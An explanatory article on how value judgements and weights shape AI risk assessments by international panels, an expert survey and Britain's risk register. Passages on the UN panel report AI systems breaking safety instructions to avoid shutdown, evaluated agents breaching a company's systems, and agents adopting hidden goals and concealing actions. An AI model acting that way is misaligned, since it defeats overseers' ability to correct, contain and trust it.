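# Value judgements in expert AI risk assessments and the disclosure of their weights

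## What an AI risk assessment is and where value judgements enter it

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement, usually published, about what harm artificial intelligence may do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Some assessments cover a single product, as when a developer tests a new model before release and decides what safeguards it needs. Others cover the technology as a whole, and governments use these when making policy.

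Governments also commission many AI risk assessments. Those that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain started the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel. Researchers run assessments too, such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks for probability and severity. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) for government agencies, international organisations, companies and research institutions. Most ministers cannot check the technical work behind such documents, so they depend on what the assessors chose to cover and put first.

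### Risk and two kinds of value

Most definitions of risk combine likelihood with severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

In the simplest case, assessors multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as a fault that is certain to kill ten people every year. This comparison works because both harms are measured in deaths, but no natural unit covers both a death and a rigged election. Even when the unit is the same, many people would do more to prevent a single disaster that kills 10,000 people than to prevent ten deaths a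 year for a thousand years, and multiplication cannot show whether they are right.

Severity also depends on what people care about. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from risk science, the study of how to assess and manage risk, in which consequences count "with respect to something that humans value". On that definition, even a large change is not a harm if it affects nothing that anyone values.

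Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic from nonepistemic values. An epistemic value is a standard for judging whether a claim is likely to be true, such as accuracy or fit with the evidence. An evaluator who distrusts a test of a model's hacking skill because small changes in the prompt shift the score is applying an epistemic value. A nonepistemic value is a moral, social or political view about what matters. An official who would prioritize AI-assisted terrorism over AI-assisted surveillance because they consider a death worse than a loss of privacy is applying a nonepistemic value. More testing could settle whether the hacking score is reliable, but not how to weigh people's privacy against lives.

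The philosopher Kevin Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, calls a scientific judgement value-laden, whatever the scientist's motives, when logic and evidence do not settle it and it has ethically or socially important consequences. Elliott writes mainly about chemicals. For example, a toxicologist who tests a substance on an unusually sensitive strain of animal may overestimate its risk, which would favour public health over industry.

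### The steps of an assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards and divides risk assessment into planning, identification, analysis and evaluation, with mitigation afterwards. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), each step of any risk calculation begins with normative judgements, or judgements about what ought to be. That is probably true, but the steps leave very different amounts of room for them. Deciding which requests count as dangerous leaves a good deal of room, while counting how often a model complies with them leaves little.

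Planning an assessment starts with deciding its scope. The World Internet Conference leaves military AI out of its assessment, citing its research focus, though it acknowledges that military uses are an important part of AI safety governance. The assessment therefore doesn't rank autonomous weapons. In effect, a harm left out at this stage has a weight of zero in everything that follows, whatever its probability. The experts may not have made this choice themselves. Elliott notes that risk managers or policymakers often decide which topics to study and which questions to ask.

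Next, the assessors must decide what counts as a harm. Chemical regulators have disagreed about this for decades in classifying endocrine disruptors, substances that act on the hormone system. In the mid-1990s, as Elliott recounts, the US Environmental Protection Agency defined an endocrine disruptor as an outside agent that interferes with the body's natural hormones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and the World Health Organization required adverse health effects. A chemical can meet the American definition but not the other, so two agencies with identical laboratory results could publish different lists of dangerous substances.

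AI assessors face a similar choice. Frontier AI companies mostly base their safety thresholds on capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a proxy for risk. Reporting a dangerous capability before it causes damage resembles using the American definition, while waiting for damage resembles using the other. The parallel is limited because chemical regulators have standard test guidelines and AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

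A common rule for judging hiring software treats a selection process as unfair if any group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women pass a screening tool, the women's rate is 78% of the men's, so the tool fails. It would pass with a cut-off of 70%. Wilson and colleagues trace the 80% figure to legal precedent and tradition, and report no empirical evidence that it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. They treat this as a gap in knowledge, which seems only half right. Research can establish how each cut-off affects applicants, but deciding how large a difference in pass rates is unfair requires a value judgement.

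During analysis, assessors must decide how much evidence to require before reporting a danger. Requiring more reduces false alarms but means missing more real dangers. Philosophers call this inductive risk, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm the error would do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the developers had required proof that the models would help novices, the same test results would not have justified extra safeguards.

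The assessors' choice of evidence also matters. The World Internet Conference draws partly on an OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards, where records rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. It cautions that growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents. Ziosi and colleagues add that incident databases may pick up the events that attract the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or the most severe. Such counts strongly support concern about deepfake fraud but provide almost no support for concern about harms that have never happened. The World Internet Conference partly corrects for this by also using model tests and expert opinion.

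Severity ratings depend on the time frame considered. In the World Internet Conference's summary table, the severity entry for misuse and crime is "Substantial actual harm", while the entry for catastrophic risks lists emerging harms followed by severe potential consequences. Misuse and crime are therefore rated on harm already done, while catastrophic risks are rated largely on harm that has yet to occur. The table does not specify how heavily future victims should count against present ones, which is a moral question.

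The unit of measurement has a similar effect. Ziosi and colleagues cite one of the example formats in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a matrix that sets a range of probabilities against a range of damage in euros. Anyone who uses it must put a price on discrimination or leave it out. The code also accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate" or "critical", but these still require comparing different kinds of harm. With a severity scale, a table that assigns different kinds of harm to common levels, somebody has to decide what loss of privacy belongs on the same level as a given number of deaths.

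Someone has to combine the different harms into an overall judgement. One method is multi-criteria analysis, which scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the results. Another is cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues consider a poor fit for frontier AI because it deals badly with public goods and with harms that are hard to measure. They also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than the evidence allows. The standards do not require one number, so assessors can report separate ratings, but readers then have to combine the ratings themselves and will probably do so quickly.

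The last step is writing the summary. Most busy readers will read only that, so the choice of what to stress there can undo a careful balance in the body of the document.

### Explicit and implicit weights

A weight is the importance an assessor gives to one kind of harm, or one criterion, when combining several into a judgement or score. Assessors may state weights explicitly as numbers or leave them implicit, in which case readers have to infer them from the order of the risks, the space each one gets or the wording.

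The World Internet Conference gives no numerical weights and sets no quantitative thresholds. It accepts that limited resources force trade-offs and calls its own judgements qualitative. Its executive summary describes misuse and crime, information integrity and critical systems as the "most pressing real-world concerns". These also come first in its list of five risk areas, followed by social and structural risks and then catastrophic and existential risks.

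The World Internet Conference lists fraud above extinction, but the order may reflect the evidence, which is most plentiful for fraud and cyberattacks. The rest of the document does not suggest that the organization cares more about fraud. The two areas at the bottom of the list receive the longest individual descriptions, and where harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the recommended response includes tests before deployment and possibly a delay. Implicit weights are ambiguous because a risk can head a list for being more likely, for being better documented or for being worse in the assessors' view. Only the last is clearly a nonepistemic judgement.

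Explicit weights make it easy to trace how value judgements affect a risk assessment. Suppose experts agree on the scores for two risks, on a scale from 0 to 100 that already accounts for likelihood. Risk X scores 80 for physical harm and 20 for political harm, while risk Y scores 30 and 75. If physical harm has a weight of 0.7 and political harm 0.3, X totals 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 and Y totals 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 75 = 43.5. Swapping the weights gives X a total of 38 and Y a total of 61.5, which reverses the ranking even though the experts' scores have not changed.

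| | Physical harm | Political harm | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 80 | 20 | 62 | 38 |
| Risk Y | 30 | 75 | 43.5 | 61.5 |

Y now leads by 61.5 to 38. No fact has changed, and no expert has revised a score.

X ranks first only when physical harm has a weight above about 0.52. Taking a plain average is also a choice of weights, 0.5 for each harm, and it puts Y narrowly ahead by 52.5 to 50. The weights cannot change which risk ranks first when one risk scores higher on every criterion. If X had also scored 80 for political harm, no set of weights could have put Y first.

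New evidence can produce the same reversal. With the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Y would overtake X if further research cut X's score for physical harm from 80 to below about 53.6. A minister who sees only that Y has moved to the top cannot tell whether the experts learned something or changed their minds about what matters. Someone with the scores and the weights could find out quickly by redoing the sum with different numbers, which analysts call a sensitivity analysis.

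In the example, experts supply the four scores and somebody else supplies the weights. Real scores may be harder to separate from value judgements, because defining a harm and deciding when the evidence is sufficient take so much judgement. This raises the question of whether experts can keep the two kinds of judgement apart. Defenders of the value-free ideal hold that nonepistemic values should play no part in weighing evidence and reaching scientific conclusions, though Elliott reports that most scholars who study the matter now reject this ideal. Two further questions are whether assessors who use weights should publish them, and whether publishing them changes what policymakers decide.

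## How two international panels choose and rank AI risks

The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI both leave implicit how they weigh different risks. Both groups of experts also promise to make no policy recommendations, but they still have to decide which harms to study and which to put first.

The two bodies overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report and also sit on the UN panel. The UN panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites the Safety Report many times. Because of this overlap, a warning that appears in both documents shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

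### How the Safety Report is made

The UK government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, published the rules in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The Chair has the final say on the scope, on who joins the writing group and on the content, down to the wording. The UN and the countries at Bletchley nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also require the report to stay neutral on policy issues and to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree.

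A strong Chair protects the text from government influence. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the opposite arrangement at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help define the questions and approve the summaries for policymakers. But a strong Chair can also set the scope without a vote, based on their own sense of what matters. The main check on this is members' right to note a differing view, which works only if they use it.

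The UK government applied its rules on the Chair and on dissent only to the first report, whose final version appeared in January 2025, and said that the procedures should be reviewed before any later one. Those rules allowed differing views to be recorded in an appendix or in footnotes, and the 2026 edition has no such appendix. This is only weak evidence that everyone agreed about priorities, because Bengio and colleagues describe the advisory panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and a member who thought privacy mattered more than cyberattacks may not have considered it their place to object.

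Readers also cannot easily tell whose priorities the 2026 edition reflects. Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team has joint discretion over the content and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it, but that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any contributor or any government.

### Narrowing the scope to emerging risks

The largest value judgement in the 2026 edition is probably its narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues limit it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

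Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for narrowing the report. Uncertainty is high at the frontier, so rigorous analysis is especially useful there. A narrower report also complements other efforts, including the UN panel. Finally, the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley emphasised safety risks at the frontier, although they acknowledge that it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. In the foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation" but doesn't say who took part or what they wanted.

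The argument from uncertainty concerns where research helps most and doesn't show that the omitted harms are smaller. A biased hiring tool does just as much damage when researchers understand it well. Uncertainty also doesn't explain which topics were dropped. The UN panel lists AI's environmental impact among its own evidence gaps because nobody has standardised how to measure and report it, so high uncertainty would have been a good reason to keep the topic.

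Dividing the work between two bodies is sensible, but a harm that one body gives less attention keeps its weight only if the other covers it. The Safety Report came out in February 2026, and the UN panel didn't meet until March. The UN panel's July report covered bias and privacy at some length, gave the environment a short passage and a possible future brief, and mentioned copyright only in passing. Copyright therefore became less prominent in both bodies' work, apparently without anyone having argued that it mattered less.

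Bengio and colleagues give the risks they cover fairly similar amounts of space, and the differences are small compared with leaving a risk out entirely. Loss of control gets about eight pages, cyberattacks get seven, biological and chemical risks get seven, and labour markets get five. Malicious use as a whole takes up about 26 of the 51 pages on risks, mainly because it is divided into four topics, while malfunctions and systemic risks have two each.

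### The UN panel's mandate and claim to balance

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the Secretary-General recommended 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

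The UN panel describes its mandate as scientific rather than political. Its job is to document scientific consensus and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At a United Nations press briefing on the day of publication, Bengio argued that making recommendations would make the panel's work very politicised, which would damage its ability to supply evidence. Recommendations are a matter for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that first took place in Geneva the following week.

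The members mostly kept to this, with some lapses. They write that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, are a step change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that moving from regulating content to regulating system design is the "most urgent governance shift required". In ordinary English, these are recommendations. However, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* reads too much into the text when it treats a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the panel's proposed response to countries' dependence on foreign AI. The panel wrote only that pooled financing, including a fund that the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help".

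The General Assembly limited the UN panel to the non-military domain, which created the panel's largest exclusion. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The members quote the resolution and explain its consequences. This makes the exclusion unusually easy to interpret, because readers can see that states set it and that it does not reflect an expert judgement that autonomous weapons are a minor risk.

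The claim to balance is much less informative. The UN panel defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a good standard for judging evidence, since it rules out treating a weak study as strong because it is encouraging. But it doesn't help a panel weigh deaths linked to chatbots against faster drug discovery, or sexual deepfakes against loss of control. Two panels could both meet the standard and still rank the same risks in opposite orders.

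The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous", and say that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa made a stronger claim at the United Nations briefing, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on", but the written disclaimer is safer to rely on.

Ressa also explained how claims got into the report. With 40 scientists from different backgrounds, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. Requiring more evidence for contested findings is a choice about inductive risk, and it may exclude real dangers that only a minority of members could see. The rule may well be right for a body whose authority depends on agreement among its 40 members, but the panel left it out of its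 written account of how it worked.

### Where the UN panel's implicit weights lie

The UN panel says in its executive summary that it concentrates on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. It doesn't define "pressing", which could mean likely, severe, imminent or neglected, and these meanings would produce different lists. For example, chatbot-linked suicides are already happening, while a pandemic created with AI's help would be far worse but may never occur.

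The order of the risks changes with the audience. In the executive summary, the members first list harms that are already under way, starting with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and then turn to possible catastrophes. The central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Ressa gave reporters at the United Nations briefing three headlines: progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. The abuse of children, which comes first in the summary, was not among them. Far more officials will hear the headlines than read the summary, so frontier risks probably get more weight in practice than the summary gives them.

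The report's wording doesn't rank the risks either. The UN panel calls children's rights an area "of particular concern", calls who gains from AI the core unresolved economic question, and counts concentrated power and the loss of a shared reality among the "foundational threats to democratic society". The panel uses strong language for each subject but never compares them, so an official with money for only one programme would have to choose without its help.

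In July the UN panel planned to publish briefs on pressing issues as they arose, and gave examples including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its next publication, released on 21 September, was the first of these briefs and covered a single risk, loss of control.

New facts prompted the change of plan. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In July, the panel's evidence that AI systems would break safety instructions to avoid being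 shut down had come from laboratories. After the breach, an assessor could reasonably have moved loss of control up the list without changing their values.

The stronger tone is harder to attribute to evidence alone. The UN panel's "default interpretation" is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind. It then describes a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel presents this concern as more serious than its default explanation, which is a judgement about severity. That judgement may be a good one, since a security lapse is easier to fix than a flaw in how companies train agents.

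The UN panel also declines to predict severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI agents will stay controllable. This reasoning is sound, but it would apply equally to AI-assisted pandemics, whose likelihood the panel called poorly understood in July. The incident, not this reasoning, explains why loss of control got a brief first.

Oweke points out that thematic briefs face less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version. Speed is useful after an incident, but the more alarming of the two documents received the lighter review. This fits poorly with Ressa's account that contested findings need the most evidence.

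### Criticism of the panel's priorities

A week after the July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to how the panel had set its priorities. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) find it unclear why the report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Readers can't tell, they argue, whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who was on the panel. They don't doubt those members' integrity.

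The criticism that the UN panel covers these topics too thinly is only partly fair. Three of the eight sections that set out its main evidence deal with the concentration of AI development, its uneven effects and the gap between countries, and two more deal with information and human rights. The criticism is fairer if it refers to the headlines.

Their point about method is much stronger. The UN panel describes its process mainly as a three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, without explaining how it selected or ranked topics. The members could have added a paragraph on how they chose despite their constraints, and they don't include one among their next steps. They can fairly reply that they had about three months and called the report preliminary. They also had no rulebook, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and left the panel to write its own procedures,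 according to Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the UN panel of smoothing over disagreement, which its mandate requires it to document. The panel did document some disagreements. It reports forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, alongside a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. On deepfakes and elections, it acknowledges that experts disagree about whether recent cases involved AI interference.

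These disagreements are all about facts and mostly between outside researchers. The panel records no case of its own members differing over which harm matters more. Such differences very likely existed among 40 people who included a philosopher, a journalist and technology company employees. Ressa told the United Nations briefing that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". That is plausible for a benchmark score or an employment figure, but much less so on whether children's safety should come before control of AI agents.

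The British rules of 2024 let government nominees record differing views in the Safety Report, and their drafters evidently thought this compatible with neutrality on policy. This weakens a reply the panel could make by extending Bengio's argument, that airing such differences would make it look political. Tucker and colleagues similarly ask the panel to publish its method, including how it sets priorities, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.

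They also complain that the UN panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on figures from developers and groups close to those developers, even though the panel itself warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models. There may be little other evidence on the newest models. Still, companies publish much more about what their models can do than about who gets hurt, so relying on their figures may draw attention towards frontier AI even if nobody on the panel intends it.

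### Criticism of the definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the problem lies in how AI is defined. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the word "designed" in its 2024 law. The UN panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who sets them.

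Salvaggio expects governments that adopt this language to ask what AI does and neglect what companies built it to do. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed" sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Salvaggio argues that companies strengthened this tendency when they trained models on human feedback, and that executives then released the resulting models. Unlike the rival definitions of an endocrine disruptor, this wording could shift responsibility for harms without changing which harms are listed.

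The UN panel has a good answer to the broader charge that it hides developers. Its chapter on information and democracy names "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm, a line that Salvaggio quotes with approval. The panel also describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Bengio told the United Nations briefing that people develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives". Salvaggio therefore goes too far in calling the people responsible effectively absent. The criticism of the definition is stronger, because legislators borrow definitions but seldom the caveats 27 pages later, and the panel could restore the word "designed" without new evidence.

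The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, makes the related complaint that the panel documents the harms chatbots cause but will not name profit as the reason for them. The panel comes close to doing so when it writes that flattery serves to prolong conversations. Researchers could study the factual question of whether a company's business model causes the harm. But whether to change the profit motive is a political question, and a panel with a non-prescriptive mandate has reason not to answer it.

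### The dispute over members' interests

Some critics suspect that money or employment influences the panel's choices. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine's representative raised a potential conflict of interest, citing the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank, according to a United Nations account of the session. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

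The UN says members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The panel adds that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Tucker and colleagues object that the July report contains no declarations by individual members. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Both accounts can be true, since a member can disclose an interest to the UN without the public seeing it. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while at the IPCC a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence.

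The dispute intensified four days after the brief on loss of control, when the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. If the report is right, the case for publishing the declarations is stronger than it was in July. But ties to AI investors could bias a ranking in either direction. They might lead members to play down the dangers of the companies' products. Salvaggio suspects the opposite, that warnings of catastrophe are free advertising for the industry because they make its products seem powerful.

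The Safety Report has attracted a similar complaint. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how the UK government gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Its first stated reason was Mila's relationship with Bengio as Chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl's complaint is that nobody has been shown to check how these roles fit together, and Kahl does not allege that anyone broke a rule in any of them. The UK government had written in 2024 that the reports should be transparent about contributors' interests.

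Declarations of interest would help with all of these complaints, but they would not disclose members' values. A member with no financial ties may still care more about losing control of AI than about losing privacy, and a register of shareholdings and employers would not show that.

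## How scored assessments combine different harms into one ranking

Unlike the two international panels, some researchers and governments score risks. They put deaths, money and other harms on one scale to produce a single ranking, and anyone who has the scale can work out the trade-offs it implies between them.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

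The 24 risks came from an existing taxonomy and range from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

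The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, first reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. With safeguards, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

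These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
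| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. The intervals show how far the averages might move with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right.

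The top five risks are close to a tie, and their order depends on which column is used to rank them. Experts gave AI misalignment, the risk that systems act against human goals, roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. False information had a much lower chance of catastrophe but a higher average severity, which puts it in fifth place, presumably because experts thought moderate harm from it very likely. Ranking by average severity counts moderate harm, while ranking by the chance of catastrophe ignores everything below the top level. Which is better depends on how much extra concern the worst outcomes deserve.

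The experts also differed from risk to risk, since they rated only the subjects they knew. Their number ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If specialists in one field worry more, or read the word "severe" differently, their risk can rank higher for that reason alone.

All the experts chose, from the whole list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. If the second explanation is right, the scale's weights differ from the experts' own.

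The experts also rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings do not change the severity scores, so a harm to people with little protection counts no more than an equal harm to anyone else.

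The probabilities call for some caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also warn that 18 risks passing 10% does not make some catastrophe nearly certain, because the survey didn't ask about the risks jointly and catastrophes may well occur together. Forecasting tournaments they cite produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in the survey.

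### What the severity scale treats as equal

The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three as examples. The last column gives the financial threshold for each level divided by the casualty threshold, assuming that "severe" begins at 100 casualties.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Implied price per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | – |
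| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | – |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | $1 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | $100,000 |

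A severity scale implies an exchange rate between two harms when it places them on the same level. A catastrophe begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The rate is lower at the top of the "severe" level, where 1 million deaths are equated with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the lower levels, "casualties" may include injured people, so the implied value of a death there could exceed $1 million.

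Governments usually put a much higher price on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the amount it considers worth spending to prevent one expected death, was about $13 million in 2023. At that price, a loss of $100 billion would equal roughly 7,700 deaths, which the survey's scale rates as severe rather than catastrophic. The comparison is imperfect because officials use the figure for small changes in everyday risks such as road accidents, but that hardly explains a 130-fold gap.

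The low price affects how to read the main finding. An expert who expected AI to cause a $100 billion loss and no deaths should have reported a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, for instance because money was easy to quantify. The figure of 18 risks could therefore reflect fears of mass death, large financial losses or political collapse, and readers can't use the scores to tell them apart.

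The researchers originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. Pilot tests with six experts showed this was too low, since by some estimates current damage already exceeds it. Raising the threshold to $100 billion made sense, but it also raised the implied price of a death tenfold, from $10,000 to $100,000. The change also left a gap between levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits none of them.

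Political harms produce stranger trade-offs. Election interference counts as "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000. Apartheid-like conditions count as "severe", the same level as a loss of $100 million, which a single corporate fraud could exceed. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and the scale they used implies an answer of between 1 and 99.

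They warn that the definitions may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be equivalent to 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. If so, the scale understates its severity a hundredfold, which matters most for risks such as power centralization. They also call the 10% line a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

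Even so, Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. One of the two they cite is American guidance on dam safety. Dam regulators worry mainly about people downstream, so their standards are more relevant to a 10% chance of a million deaths than to a 10% chance of losing $100 billion.

Averaging the five levels adds another value judgement, because it treats every step between levels as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm and another has an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Both average 3. If the harm is purely financial, the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The scale also stops at 5, so the death of 1 million people scores the same as human extinction.

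None of the scale's ten categories covers harm to animals or to AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The researchers told experts to adapt the human and civil rights category, which many found difficult, and they caution that the resulting low ratings don't mean the risk is unimportant. The scale also has no category for psychological harm, which may be part of the reason overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, scored so much lower for severity than for concern.

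### How Britain combines impact scores

Governments face the same problem when they rank floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the number of risks at 95. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5.

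The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, then combines the scores. The dimensions are human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Neither the register nor the government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition gives the weights or formula, so readers can't tell whether the seven dimensions count equally.

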